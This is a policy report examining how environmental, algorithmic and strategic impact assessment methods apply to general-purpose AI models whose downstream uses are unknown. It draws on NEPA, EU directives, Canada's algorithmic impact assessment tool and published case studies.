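# Assessing the impacts of general-purpose AI models whose uses are not known in advance

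## What does an impact assessment need to know?

An impact assessment is a structured study of the likely effects of a proposed action and of ways to reduce any harm. Governments and companies commission one before they decide whether to go ahead. The first impact assessments were environmental. The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1969, and more than 180 countries now have some form of environmental impact assessment for projects such as roads, dams, mines and power stations. Assessors have since applied the method to health, privacy, human rights and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

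Impact assessment methods fit general-purpose AI models badly. These models can do many kinds of task, and the organisations that train them release them without knowing what most people will do with them. Environmental assessors, by contrast, usually start with a proposed project and its site, and they rely on both at nearly every step.

### The steps, and what each one assumes

Laws and textbooks divide impact assessment into different steps, but most include screening, scoping, a baseline, alternatives, prediction, a judgement of significance, mitigation, public comment and monitoring. Suppose a company wants to put forty wind turbines on a ridge above two villages.

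In screening, the first step, an authority decides whether the proposal needs an assessment and how thorough it should be. The authority considers the proposal's type, size and location, which works because officials have seen wind farms before and know roughly what they do. In scoping, the assessor then picks the effects worth studying, mostly based on location. On this ridge, they might be noise and the effects on birds, bats, the view and the peat under the foundations. The assessor leaves out fisheries because the site is inland.

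The baseline is the conditions that would exist without the project. Surveyors spend a year or more recording which birds cross the ridge, at what height and in which months, and how quiet the villages are at night. They assume that without turbines the ridge would stay much as it is or change in ways they can forecast.

Alternatives to a wind farm might include fewer turbines, another layout, another ridge, or no wind farm at all. The range of alternatives depends on the project's purpose. If the purpose is to supply the region with electricity, a solar farm could be an alternative, but a road bypass could not. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* makes this link explicit by requiring every environmental document to include a short statement of the action's purpose and need.

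Prediction is where the earlier steps pay off. A common way to estimate bird deaths multiplies three terms:

deaths per year = N × p × (1 − a)

Here N is the number of flights a year that would pass through the space the blades sweep if birds ignored the turbines, p is the chance that a blade hits a bird passing through, and a is the share of birds that avoid the turbines. The baseline survey gives N, the size and speed of the blades and the size of the bird determine p, and studies at existing wind farms give a. With invented figures of 2,000 flights, a one-in-ten chance of a hit and 98% avoidance, the estimate is 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.02, or four deaths a year.

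Whether four deaths are significant depends partly on facts and partly on values. Losing four gulls a year hardly matters to a large colony, but losing four eagles a year could wipe out a local population of twelve. The assessor has to know who or what is affected, and how much of the effect they can withstand.

Mitigation might mean moving six turbines out of a flight path or stopping the blades during migration. Either measure works only if the company controls the turbines and can be held to its promises through a permit. Public comment requires the authority to know whom to tell. That is easy here, and the villagers may well know things about the ridge that the surveyors missed. For monitoring, someone searches for carcasses under the turbines and compares the count with the predicted four. Such predictions can be badly wrong, but people can discover the error because they know where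 to look.

### What the law requires

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), US federal agencies sort their actions into three levels of review. The lightest is the categorical exclusion, for classes of action that normally have no significant effect. The Federal Railroad Administration, for example, excludes the drilling of test bores for soil samples. *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) cites an official estimate that exclusions make up over 95% of all NEPA reviews. Agencies have typically created exclusions by checking that similar past actions did no significant harm. Many exclusions do not apply in "extraordinary circumstances", such as when a site is unusually sensitive.

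The middle level is the environmental assessment. If no exclusion applies, an agency prepares one when it foresees no significant effect or does not know whether the effect would be significant. The assessment leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to the top level, an environmental impact statement. The law requires a statement when a significant effect is reasonably foreseeable. As of March 2026, the U.S. Code limited an assessment to 75 pages and one year, and a statement to 150 pages (300 for extraordinary complexity) and two years, though agencies could extend the deadlines.

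These rules are changing. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, withdrew its government-wide regulations in April 2025, so agencies now rely on their own. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (2026), for example, have a chapter for each of the three levels. The president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), the bill senators introduced in September kept the three levels but let agencies combine exclusions to cover a single action and gave them 180 days to revise their procedures.

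The European Union has two directives on environmental assessment. The first, on environmental impact assessment, dates from 1985 and covers individual projects. Some projects, such as motorways and large power stations, always need an assessment. For others, such as wind farms, national authorities decide case by case or by setting thresholds. Critics pointed out that by the time anyone assesses a particular road, a ministry has often already decided to build more roads, and the assessor cannot reopen that decision. The second directive, adopted in 2001, therefore covers public plans and programmes that set the framework for later projects, such as a regional plan that decides how much wind power to build and in which areas. Specialists call this strategic environmental assessment. American agencies prepare similar assessments, called programmatic documents, and can draw on them when they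 review each project.

Both systems mostly leave the decision to officials. An EU authority has to take the findings into account but may still approve the project. In the United States, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the Supreme Court in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) that NEPA is "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*). The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), drafted to replace the whole text of H.R. 2347, also describes the product of a NEPA review as "an informational document" and says that the review does not require any particular outcome. An agency can study the eagles, publish the expected deaths and let the company build anyway, unless another law, such as one on endangered species, prevents it. The study still has some force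 because it puts the expected harm on the public record before the decision, and a court can send the decision back if the agency skipped the study.

An impact assessment does not carry a veto, so its value depends mostly on the information it contains about the likely effects.

### How a general-purpose model reaches people

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "foundation models" for what EU law calls general-purpose AI models. It describes them as technologies that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then power a variety of downstream applications. A hospital patient, for example, might encounter a model through one of these applications.

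After training a model, a developer can offer access to it through an interface. The model then stays on computers that the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can instead publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the weights, run the model privately, train it further and pass copies on.

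A product builder, perhaps a small software company, then adds instructions, a connection to medical records and a screen for nurses. The hospital that buys the product is the deployer, the party that puts it to a particular use. The last person in the chain is the patient, who never uses the software and may not know it exists.

The number of companies between a model's developer and its users varies. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter deals with the developer directly, while some products pass through several builders. But many products are commonly built on one model, and the people who know the model are then far removed from the people who know how it is used. For example, staff at a hospital that uses the model know their patients but little about how the developer trained it, and the developer has tested the model without ever seeing the hospital.

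### A hospital triage tool

An impact assessment of a product that ranks emergency department patients by urgency could follow the usual steps without much difficulty, because the setting is known. Screening would be simple, since a wrong ranking can kill. The scope would include urgent cases ranked too low, errors that fall more heavily on some groups of patients, and nurses coming to trust the rankings too much. The purpose is narrow enough to suggest alternatives, such as keeping the present system, buying a rival product, or using the tool only as a second opinion.

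The baseline is how well nurses do the job now, which the assessor can measure from the hospital's records. The assessor can then run the tool on last year's arrivals. Suppose 1,000 of those patients needed immediate care, the nurses ranked 80 of them too low, and the tool would have ranked 50 too low. From this, the assessor would predict 30 fewer misses a year. The assessor can also check who the 50 are, because the tool could do better overall but worse for some patients, such as those who speak little English. Doctors can judge how much each kind of miss matters. The hospital can let nurses overrule the tool, consult staff and patient groups, and count the misses after launch.

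The forecast is less certain than this suggests, because nurses may work differently once they have the tool, and tests on old records won't show that change. Still, the assessor knows what to measure and where. Algorithmic impact assessment, a project-style assessment of a single AI system in its setting, relies on that knowledge.

### The model itself

Now take the developer's own decision, to release the underlying model through an interface or as weights.

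The data centre where the developer trains or runs the model is easy to assess. It has an address, a grid connection, cooling equipment and neighbours, so an assessor can treat it much like a factory. Bommasani and colleagues leave the environmental effects of data centres out of their report on governing models, which seems reasonable. The model's uses are harder to assess because they are not known in advance.

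NEPA serves here only as a pattern, since a private model release is not obviously a federal action. Its screening step already goes wrong for general-purpose models. Exclusions are based on a record of similar actions that proved harmless, but a single model release allows both harmless and dangerous uses. An action whose significance is unknown goes to the middle level of review, where an official tries to find out, in a document of up to 75 pages, whether its effects are significant. For a model release, that official would face the same unknown.

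When scoping an assessment of a general-purpose model, assessors have no site to help them decide which impacts to study. They can leave fisheries out of an assessment of an inland wind farm because of its location, but they have no comparable reason to leave out medicine, fraud, schoolwork or weapons research for a model that can help with all of them. They can list subjects to worry about, as developers do, but the list will include only what its writers thought of.

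The baseline differs between uses and changes over time. The nurses' present error rate, for example, doesn't show how well tenants now understand their leases. Baselines change partly because other developers keep releasing models. If a fraudster could get the same help from a rival's model, the added effect of this release may look close to zero. Every developer could truthfully say this of its own release while the releases together increased fraud.

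An assessment can still compare alternatives when a model's uses are unknown. A purpose as broad as "to be useful" doesn't determine which uses to compare, but the developer can compare ways of releasing the model, such as delaying release, opening access in stages, or offering an interface while keeping the weights private.

Not knowing a model's uses in advance impairs prediction more than any other part of the assessment. In the bird formula, *N* would become the number of times people use the model for a given purpose, *p* the chance that one use does harm, and *a* the share of errors that somebody catches in time. The developer can write this formula for any use it thinks of. Before release, however, it can at best guess *N*, and it cannot do even that for products nobody has invented yet. Both *p* and *a* depend heavily on the builder and the deployer. For the same model, a hospital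 with careful nurses would have a very different value of *a* from one without.

The *Seven County* case shows how environmental law treats effects this indirect. It concerned a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah, and opponents wanted the agency to study the extra drilling and refining that would follow. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for the railway's backers. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court held that NEPA does not require agencies to assess separate projects that the proposed one might lead to. That limit still leaves much to study about a railway, such as the land it crosses and the noise of the trains. But an assessor who applied it to a general-purpose model would exclude the triage tool and every other product built on the model, and would have little left to examine beyond the computing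 itself.

When a model's uses are unknown, assessors can't identify the people it will affect. They also can't easily judge how significant an impact would be, because the same error is trivial in a recipe and grave in a drug dose. Public comment is difficult too. A developer can invite anyone to respond, but the people with the most at stake, such as the patients of a hospital that has not yet bought the model, have no reason to think the notice concerns them.

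The options for mitigation and monitoring depend heavily on how the model is released. If the developer offers access through an interface, it can refuse certain requests, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model. It can also study patterns of use, though it seldom learns the outcome of a request, such as what happened to a patient. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of these abilities. Others can train the refusals out of their copies, and the developer cannot recall a copy or count how many are running.

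## How has project-style assessment worked for AI systems?

Algorithmic impact assessment grew out of proposals for government software with a known use. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed that police departments write "algorithmic impact statements" before adopting predictive policing tools, which forecast where crimes will happen or who is likely to be involved. He modeled them on environmental impact statements. A department would have to compare the available tools, including how well each worked and whether it might discriminate.

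A year later, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a version for all kinds of public agencies. Their report for the AI Now Institute, a research group, also borrowed from NEPA. They acknowledged that environmental impact statements had not solved environmental problems, but thought the statements had made federal agencies more sensitive to the environment and helped inform the public.

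Under their scheme, an agency starts the assessment before it acquires a system. It publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", discloses the purpose and reach of each system it has or wants, assesses the likely harms, and plans how outside researchers will get access. The public then comments. Anyone who thinks the agency has hidden a system or assessed it badly can complain to an oversight body and, if that fails, go to court. The agency repeats the assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years, with a lighter update if little has changed.

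Reisman and colleagues wanted all this to happen before anyone signed a contract, while officials could still negotiate or refuse. They cite the New Orleans police, who received an analytics platform from the company Palantir for free. Because the city did not buy it in the usual way, the city council had little chance to notice it. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

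### Canada's mandatory questionnaire

Canada made assessment compulsory for much of its federal government. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. The directive covers systems departments have built or bought since April 2020 that make or support administrative decisions, which are those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives examples such as assessing applications for benefits, deciding who may enter the country and approving medicines. The directive applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency.

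Officials assess a system by answering an online questionnaire. As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
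| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The points from these questions add up to a raw score, R. The mitigation questions give a separate score, M, of up to 77 points, which lowers the result only if it reaches 80% of the maximum:

score = R, if M is below 0.8 × 77

score = 0.85 × R, if M is 0.8 × 77 or more

The score as a percentage of 169 then determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) above that. Mitigation points lower the score only if a department has at least 62 of them. For example, a system with a raw score of 90 (53%) stays at Level III with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score drops to 76.5 (45%) and it moves to Level II.

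A higher level brings stricter duties, such as more human involvement in decisions. Departments must also arrange a peer review at Levels II to IV, by at least one expert at Levels II and III, according to Government of Canada guidance (2025). Duties at every level include getting legal advice, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions. A department completes the form when it begins designing a system and again before launch, then publishes the final version.

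The form has grown. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The start page of an older edition, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, gave a completion time of at least 35 minutes. That is far shorter than a year-long bird count on a ridge, although officials may need much longer to gather the answers.

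### What Canadian departments have published

Departments have published few assessments. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, in The Conversation, reported only 18. The World Privacy Forum counted 22 in August 2024, and its *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned systems at the immigration department. Both counts are about two years old, so the total has probably risen.

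In November 2025 the government published a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Comparing these 409 systems with the 22 assessments doesn't show how many departments are ignoring the rules, because some systems are still in development and many may have nothing to do with administrative decisions. Das and colleagues found that 86% were for internal use, but an internal tool can still fall under the directive, for example if it summarises a client's file for the officer who decides whether that client is eligible. The register fields they list do not include whether a department has completed an assessment, so the size of any shortfall is unclear.

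Das and colleagues also coded the descriptions in the register. Departments wrote much more about technical capabilities and efficiency than about the judgement and training staff need to use the systems or how uncertain the outputs are. The first author did the initial coding and the team settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not measure agreement between independent coders. The study is evidence about how departments describe AI, and the team did not test the systems.

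Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, also criticized a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. They objected that yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high, gave officials no room to explain, and that the assessment lacked detail about the tool's design. They feared that the form might work mainly as a rubber stamp.

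Their complaint about the lack of room is too broad, because other questions do call for written answers. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model in employment insurance, officials said they wanted to reduce a backlog of recalculations and let staff concentrate on the cases that matter most to claimants. The next question was how they would keep the system "confined to addressing the client needs identified above". They began by saying it was important to follow the Treasury Board's guidelines, which tells a reader little about the model.

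Canadian officials told the World Privacy Forum that assessments improve when lawyers and specialists in the relevant service work on them with computing staff. This is plausible, since computing departments often completed the early assessments alone, but it is the officials' impression, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### What happens when people carry out assessments

The largest study of practice comes from an audio-streaming company. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) draws on 107 assessments and interviews with eight people there. Teams that built recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems answered more than two dozen questions, including whether they had measured unequal outcomes for "creators or listeners" and what they had changed to prevent harm.

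Ashar and colleagues sorted the teams' difficulties into three groups. Some were technical, such as how to test for bias or adequate representation. Others came from old infrastructure and from responsibilities spread across a large organisation. The rest concerned staff time and priorities. The company did not treat the forms as full audits and used them partly to find systems that needed a closer look. The study is good evidence of what hinders practitioners but weaker evidence of whether assessment reduces harm, since it relied on the company's own teams and did not involve listeners or musicians who might have been harmed.

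*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) describes a smaller exercise, in which researchers developed a report template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. The researchers thought existing reports paid too little attention to how people actually use a system. Participants wanted to use the template both early, to guide the design of particular uses, and before launch, for compliance.

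A case in San José, California, shows more clearly what an assessment can change. In July 2023 the city council told staff to test whether cameras could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle, and companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes and dumped rubbish, and also tents and vehicles that people were living in. Researchers at the institute Data & Society were already running an assessment with community groups when *The Guardian* put the story on its front page.

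Residents had told the researchers that the city might use the software to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing, and asked whether its purpose was enforcement, safety or connecting people to services. *The Guardian* raised many of the same concerns, and the city then dropped lived-in vehicles and encampments from its goals and turned to road safety. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, conclude that the article influenced the city more than their own assessment. But they note that road safety had emerged as a priority for residents during the assessment. The two influences are hard to separate in a single case. The article may have made the city want to change its goals, and the assessment may have given it an alternative.

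The case is also relevant to general-purpose models because the same cameras can find both potholes and tents. Most of what residents feared depended on which objects the city looked for and what it did after finding them.

### When the measurements drift from the harm

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that assessors construct "impacts" so that they can measure them, whereas harms are what happens to people. In an environmental assessment, the measured impact might be the concentration of a pollutant in a river, while the harms are illness, spoiled crops and the loss of a place to swim. Linking the two takes several kinds of experts, from chemists who know how a toxin moves through groundwater to doctors who know what it does to the body. If assessors stop at the measurement, an organisation can meet its target while people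 are still harmed.

Data & Society's *Measuring Justice* describes an early environmental case, the impact statement for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. The statement covered ecological effects on people and wildlife but did not fully examine what construction would do to Inuit ways of life. Supporters of the pipeline then used the statement to justify building it.

Metcalf and colleagues accept that assessors need measurements, but ask them to choose ones as close as possible to the harm and to involve the people affected. They also argue that an assessment produces accountability only if it goes to a "forum", a body that can demand changes. In human rights assessments, the company that commissions the study often also decides what to do about the findings. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, add that inviting the public to take part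 doesn't by itself make an organisation accountable to the public. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (Moss and colleagues, 2021) turns these ideas into a framework of ten components for judging any assessment process, including its methods, who conducts it, who can read it and how people obtain redress.

The Canadian form is open to some of this criticism. Departments score their own systems, although the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance and experts review the riskier ones. The weights are also odd, since a department can collect more points for the data it uses (55) than for everything the decision might do to people and the environment (52). A single score lets officials apply stricter rules to riskier systems without arguing over each one, but it gives them little information about who gets hurt.

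The gap between measurement and harm would probably be wider for a general-purpose model. In a hospital, the number of urgent patients that a triage tool ranks too low is close to a direct measure of harm. A developer with no particular hospital in mind can report its model's score on medical questions, which is one kind of pre-release evaluation, but that score is a much less direct measure of harm to patients.

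### Why a company might comply in form only

Four years after his policing proposal, Selbst was less hopeful about one part of impact assessment. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) distinguishes two goals of a legal duty to assess. One is to make companies think about social effects early and reduce them before development, and the other is to leave a record of decisions and tests from which policymakers can learn.

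He expects the early-mitigation goal to be hard to reach, at least in the short term. Only the people building a system know enough to assess it, so the law has to leave them a good deal of discretion. Companies have reasons to use that discretion to avoid liability and protect profits. A company might define the possible harms narrowly, choose tests it expects to pass and still submit a complete form.

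Selbst still thinks such a law would be worthwhile, because records can be useful even when compliance is incomplete. Regulators could see what companies test for and what they overlook, and the work might eventually help make accountability a normal part of the industry's culture. He advises regulators to learn how developers work and ask for information at natural pauses in development.

Selbst's argument is a prediction based on how organisations tend to behave, and the limited evidence mostly fits it. Teams at the streaming company struggled to prioritise responsibility work even though their employer had asked for it, and San José changed course under outside pressure. His case for records is harder to check. A record helps policymakers only if they can obtain it, and a private company may never publish its assessment unless a law requires it to.

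### One document for a system that keeps changing

Mehta and colleagues worry instead that AI documentation has inherited a problem from environmental statements, which dealt with projects one at a time and so made it hard to see the whole. A model card, for example, is a short document that reports a model's intended use and its test results at one moment. It would explain little about BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models with safety filters and user feedback, because the performance of each part depended on the others.

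Mehta and colleagues prefer documents that developers keep updating. One candidate is the Reward Report, in which designers write down what they want a system to optimise, how they expect it to behave and which outside groups they will answer to. After launch, the designers check those expectations and log every change to the system. Mehta and colleagues admit that Reward Reports do not yet track performance well over time, and suggest adding standard tests and organised user feedback.

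On paper, existing frameworks already address part of this criticism. Reisman and colleagues proposed regular renewal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required scheduled updates even before its 2025 revision. Under the current guide, a department must reassess a system after upgrading its analytical abilities, changing the group of clients it affects or using it for another service. Routine retraining that makes no significant difference does not trigger reassessment.

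These rules work if the department knows when something has changed. The developer of a general-purpose model may update it while the product built on it looks the same. A school could also start using an unchanged model to mark essays, and the developer's log would show no change.

### Filling in the forms for a general-purpose model

The Canadian directive does not apply to private developers, but if one completed the questionnaire for a new model, it would have little trouble with the questions about the system and the algorithm. The developer knows who built the model, what it can do and whether it keeps learning in use.

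The project questions are harder because they cover the reasons for automating a service and the needs of its clients, and the developer has no such service or clients. It could promise to keep the model within its intended use only by defining that use so broadly that the promise meant nothing. It would have to leave the decision question blank, and most of the impact questions depend on that answer, since nobody can judge whether an effect is lasting or reversible without knowing what was decided. Under data, the developer could describe its training data but not the data that a hospital or benefits office will later feed in. Somebody else would also have to provide recourse for people who want to contest a decision.

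The Secretariat tells officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose the developer does this for every question about the decision, the impact and the data, and those options are worth zero. Even with the worst possible answers to all other questions, the model's raw score could not exceed 22 + 17 + 15 = 54 points out of 169, or 32%, which would place it at Level II, "moderate impact", at most. If the rule were to choose the highest-scoring option instead, the same unknowns would add 8 + 52 + 55 = 115 points, or 68%, and the model would start at Level III. The result would depend more on the rule for missing answers than on anything about the model. However, the Secretariat wrote its instruction for departments with a few gaps in their knowledge, and few departments would launch a system without knowing what it decides.

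The AI Now framework would become difficult to apply earlier, when an agency decides what to assess. Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to assess a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but not the spell-checker an official runs on her meeting notes. One general-purpose model can do both jobs. A developer required to disclose the model's purpose and reach could write little more than "general assistance" and "anyone". The developer also couldn't ask an equivalent of the streaming company's question about creators and listeners, because it doesn't know which groups to compare.

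International standards leave more room for unknown uses. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI, calls for organisations to have a process for assessing effects on individuals and societies. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, offers guidance on how to do so and covers foreseeable uses and misuse as well as intended ones. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno, 2024) also includes unintended uses and misuse among its criteria for a meaningful assessment. A developer could therefore sensibly assess each use it thinks of, but would still be guessing how common that use will be.

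Canada's approach is to assess each use. The directive applies when officials use generative AI to summarise a client's information to help decide eligibility, but not when they use it to summarise an unclassified news article for colleagues. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* records one such assessment, for a search assistant that summarises policies for staff who handle pay cases. The department can answer the assessment's questions because the task and the users are known.

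That approach gives the work to those with the relevant knowledge, but different organisations may repeatedly examine the same technology. If one Canadian department gives a system to another for a different service, the second needs an updated assessment. The Netherlands has encountered this problem with its own assessment for algorithms and fundamental rights, which is separate from the one in the EU's AI Act. After testing it in several public bodies, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) published recommendations that included better coordination between organisations, especially where municipalities use the same algorithms.

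## What does strategic assessment do differently?

A strategic assessment examines a plan, programme or policy rather than a single project. *Improving Decision-Making for the Energy Transition* (Dalal-Clayton and Scott-Brown, 2024) gives as one reason for this that project assessments focused on immediate, local effects and rarely addressed the combined effects of other developments. *Strategic environmental assessment* (Tetlow and Hanusch, 2012) traces the name to a report for the European Commission in the late 1980s, although NEPA had by then covered agencies' programmes as well as their projects for almost twenty years.

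### The same ridge, one level up

Suppose a regional authority had adopted a wind plan before any company chose the ridge for its forty turbines. The plan set how much wind power the region would allow, where, and on what conditions. The assessment of that plan would differ in most respects from the company's assessment of the ridge.

| Feature | Project assessment | Strategic assessment |
|---|---|---|
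| Trigger | Someone seeks consent for a project that is likely to have significant effects | A public authority prepares a plan that sets the framework for later consents |
| Author | Usually the company behind the project, or consultants it pays | The planning authority, usually with hired experts |
| Alternatives | How to build: layout, size, equipment | Whether to build, how much, what kind and where |
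| Level of detail | Measurements at one site | Roughly as much as the plan itself contains |
| Time horizon | The life of the project | Longer, including projects nobody has proposed yet |
| Uncertainty | A forecast for one defined design | Scenarios and broad comparisons, then monitoring for surprises |
| Legal consequence | The authority must consider the findings before it decides on consent | The authority must consider the findings before it adopts the plan, and any binding rules in the plan then apply to later projects |

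The most important difference is in the alternatives each assessment can consider. Tetlow and Hanusch cite the view that a project assessment deals mainly with how a development should be carried out, while a strategic assessment can affect which development is chosen. The company on the ridge can move six turbines, but it is unlikely to propose a solar farm on somebody else's land. The regional authority can compare the ridge with the coast, wind with solar power, or both with a scheme to cut electricity use.

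Strategic assessment examines this wider choice in less detail. The European Union's *Directive 2001/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires the environmental report to include only the information that the authority can reasonably provide, given current knowledge, the detail in the plan and the stage of the decision. The authority can leave some questions to a later assessment. Regional planners might map the main bird migration routes and keep turbines off them, but they would not spend a year counting birds on every ridge.

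The directive also makes some allowance for what assessors don't know. The report must describe how the environment would probably change without the plan, and any difficulties they had, such as a lack of know-how. After adoption, governments must monitor the plan's significant effects so that they can spot unforeseen harm early and act on it.

An authority that assesses its own plan has an interest in the result, like the wind company. It must consult environmental agencies and the public on the draft. Once it adopts the plan, it must also publish a statement explaining how it used the findings and why it chose this plan over the alternatives.

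### When a plan "sets the framework"

The directive applies only to plans that a public authority prepares or adopts, that "legislative, regulatory or administrative provisions" require, and that set the framework for future development consent. Assessment is automatic if the plan belongs to a listed sector, such as energy, transport, telecommunications or land use, and the later projects are of kinds listed in the separate directive on projects. For other framework-setting plans, and for small local ones, national authorities decide whether significant effects are likely. Budget plans and plans that serve only national defence or civil emergencies are exempt.

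Most of the argument in court has been about what "framework" means. According to the EU Court of Justice rulings collected in the European Commission's *Environmental Assessment of Certain Plans and Programmes* (2022), a plan sets the framework for projects if it lays down "a significant body of criteria and detailed rules" for approving and carrying them out, for example on their location, size or operating conditions. The court considers how important the rules are rather than how many there are, so that an authority cannot avoid assessment by splitting one plan into several small measures.

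In June 2020 the Court ruled that a decree and a circular setting general conditions for wind turbine permits needed their own assessment, Agence Europe reported. Two nature protection measures fell outside the directive. A decree in Wallonia, Belgium, set conservation objectives for the region's protected sites, but the regional objectives were only indicative, and binding ones came later for each site. A Bavarian regulation protected a landscape through general prohibitions and compulsory permits, but it contained too little detail about the projects. A measure on an important subject may therefore set no framework if it leaves later decisions open.

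The Court of Justice of the European Union has read "required" broadly. A plan counts as required if national law sets out who may adopt it and by what procedure, even if nobody has to adopt it. *Friends of the Irish Environment (Project Ireland 2040)* (2024) limited this reading. Ireland's government had adopted a national planning framework in 2018 using only its general executive power under the constitution. The Irish Supreme Court considered that the document set a framework for later consents, but the directive did not apply because no specific law regulated the document's adoption. More detailed plans that carry out the national one may still need an assessment.

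Another Irish case could extend the directive or confirm its limits. In July 2025 the housing minister issued design guidelines for apartments without an environmental report, and four councillors and a journalist challenged them. The High Court sent questions to the EU court on 10 February 2026, and Fanagan and Collins (2026), in *Update on the McDonald challenge to the Apartment Guidelines*, expected an answer to take 12 to 18 months. The Irish Times' *Controversial new apartment standards open for public consultation amid legal challenge* (2026) reports that replacement standards came out in June 2026 with an 85-page report on their environmental impact. Design standards apply to a type of building wherever someone builds it, so they resemble rules for a software product more than a zoning map does.

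If an authority skips a required assessment, national courts must use the powers they have to stop the plan from taking effect. In one case, the EU court allowed an exception for a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply, but only for as long as strictly necessary.

### Two schools of strategic assessment

Specialists disagree about what an assessor should do with a plan. One school applies the same procedure to plans as to projects, so the assessor describes present conditions, predicts how the draft plan would change them and proposes ways to reduce the harm. Dalal-Clayton and Scott-Brown call this approach "impacts-led" and estimate that most strategic assessments worldwide follow it. Lobos and Partidário, in *Rationale behind the current practice in Strategic Environmental Assessment (SEA)*, also found that practice was still strongly tied to project assessment, although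 the theory had moved away from it.

Practitioners have had good reasons to keep their existing approach. A wind power plan specifies areas and quantities, so an assessor can compare it with a map of eagle nests and predict which version of the plan would put fewer nests at risk. Outsiders can check the prediction, and a court can check whether the authority carried out the assessment. The authority also has to publish the findings, even if it dislikes them.

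The other school doubts that better predictions lead to better decisions. Tetlow and Hanusch recount that early theorists assumed they would, until critics pointed out that environmental evidence is only one of many influences on a plan, along with politics. A report on a finished draft may also come too late. Assessors of this school therefore join the planners early and help to shape the options. They look for "decision windows", moments when information can still change a choice. Slides from the Slovenian government's *SEA* (2018) contrast wanting an assessment to get "permission to proceed" with wanting one to work out "how to get to where we want to go".

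The best evidence for working this way comes from Namibia, where assessors spent about ten years working alongside the teams writing rural land use plans for five regions. The two groups met at the start, consulted villagers together and shared data and maps. The assessors could warn against unsuitable developments while the plans were still easy to change, and the planners dropped some of them before the final version. The account, reproduced by Dalal-Clayton and Scott-Brown, comes from an assessment practitioner, and nobody can know what the plans would have looked like without the assessors.

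Assessors who work inside policy-making often start from objectives, asking whether a policy would help or hinder a goal such as cleaner rivers rather than trying to forecast every change in the rivers. Dalal-Clayton and Scott-Brown recommend this "objectives-led" approach where baseline data are poor, or where a policy is so general that nobody could trace particular effects to it. They also say it is more influential, but give little evidence for this. However, an assessor who has helped to write a plan is in a weak position to criticise it, and when assessors exert their influence in meetings, outsiders have little to check.

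Nooteboom, in *Making SEA Great Again with Artificial Intelligence*, takes the second school furthest. His paper is mainly about using AI to help with assessments, but his argument about who makes decisions applies more widely. The law can require a strategic assessment only when a competent authority has a formal decision to make. Yet a change as large as the energy transition depends on so many governments, companies and citizens that no one could carry out an overall plan. He wants authorities to work together voluntarily, agree on a procedure and announce it, so that the public comes to expect them to follow it. He cites experience in Senegal, but the paper is theoretical. He also concedes that no procedure can force powerful interests to protect weak ones.

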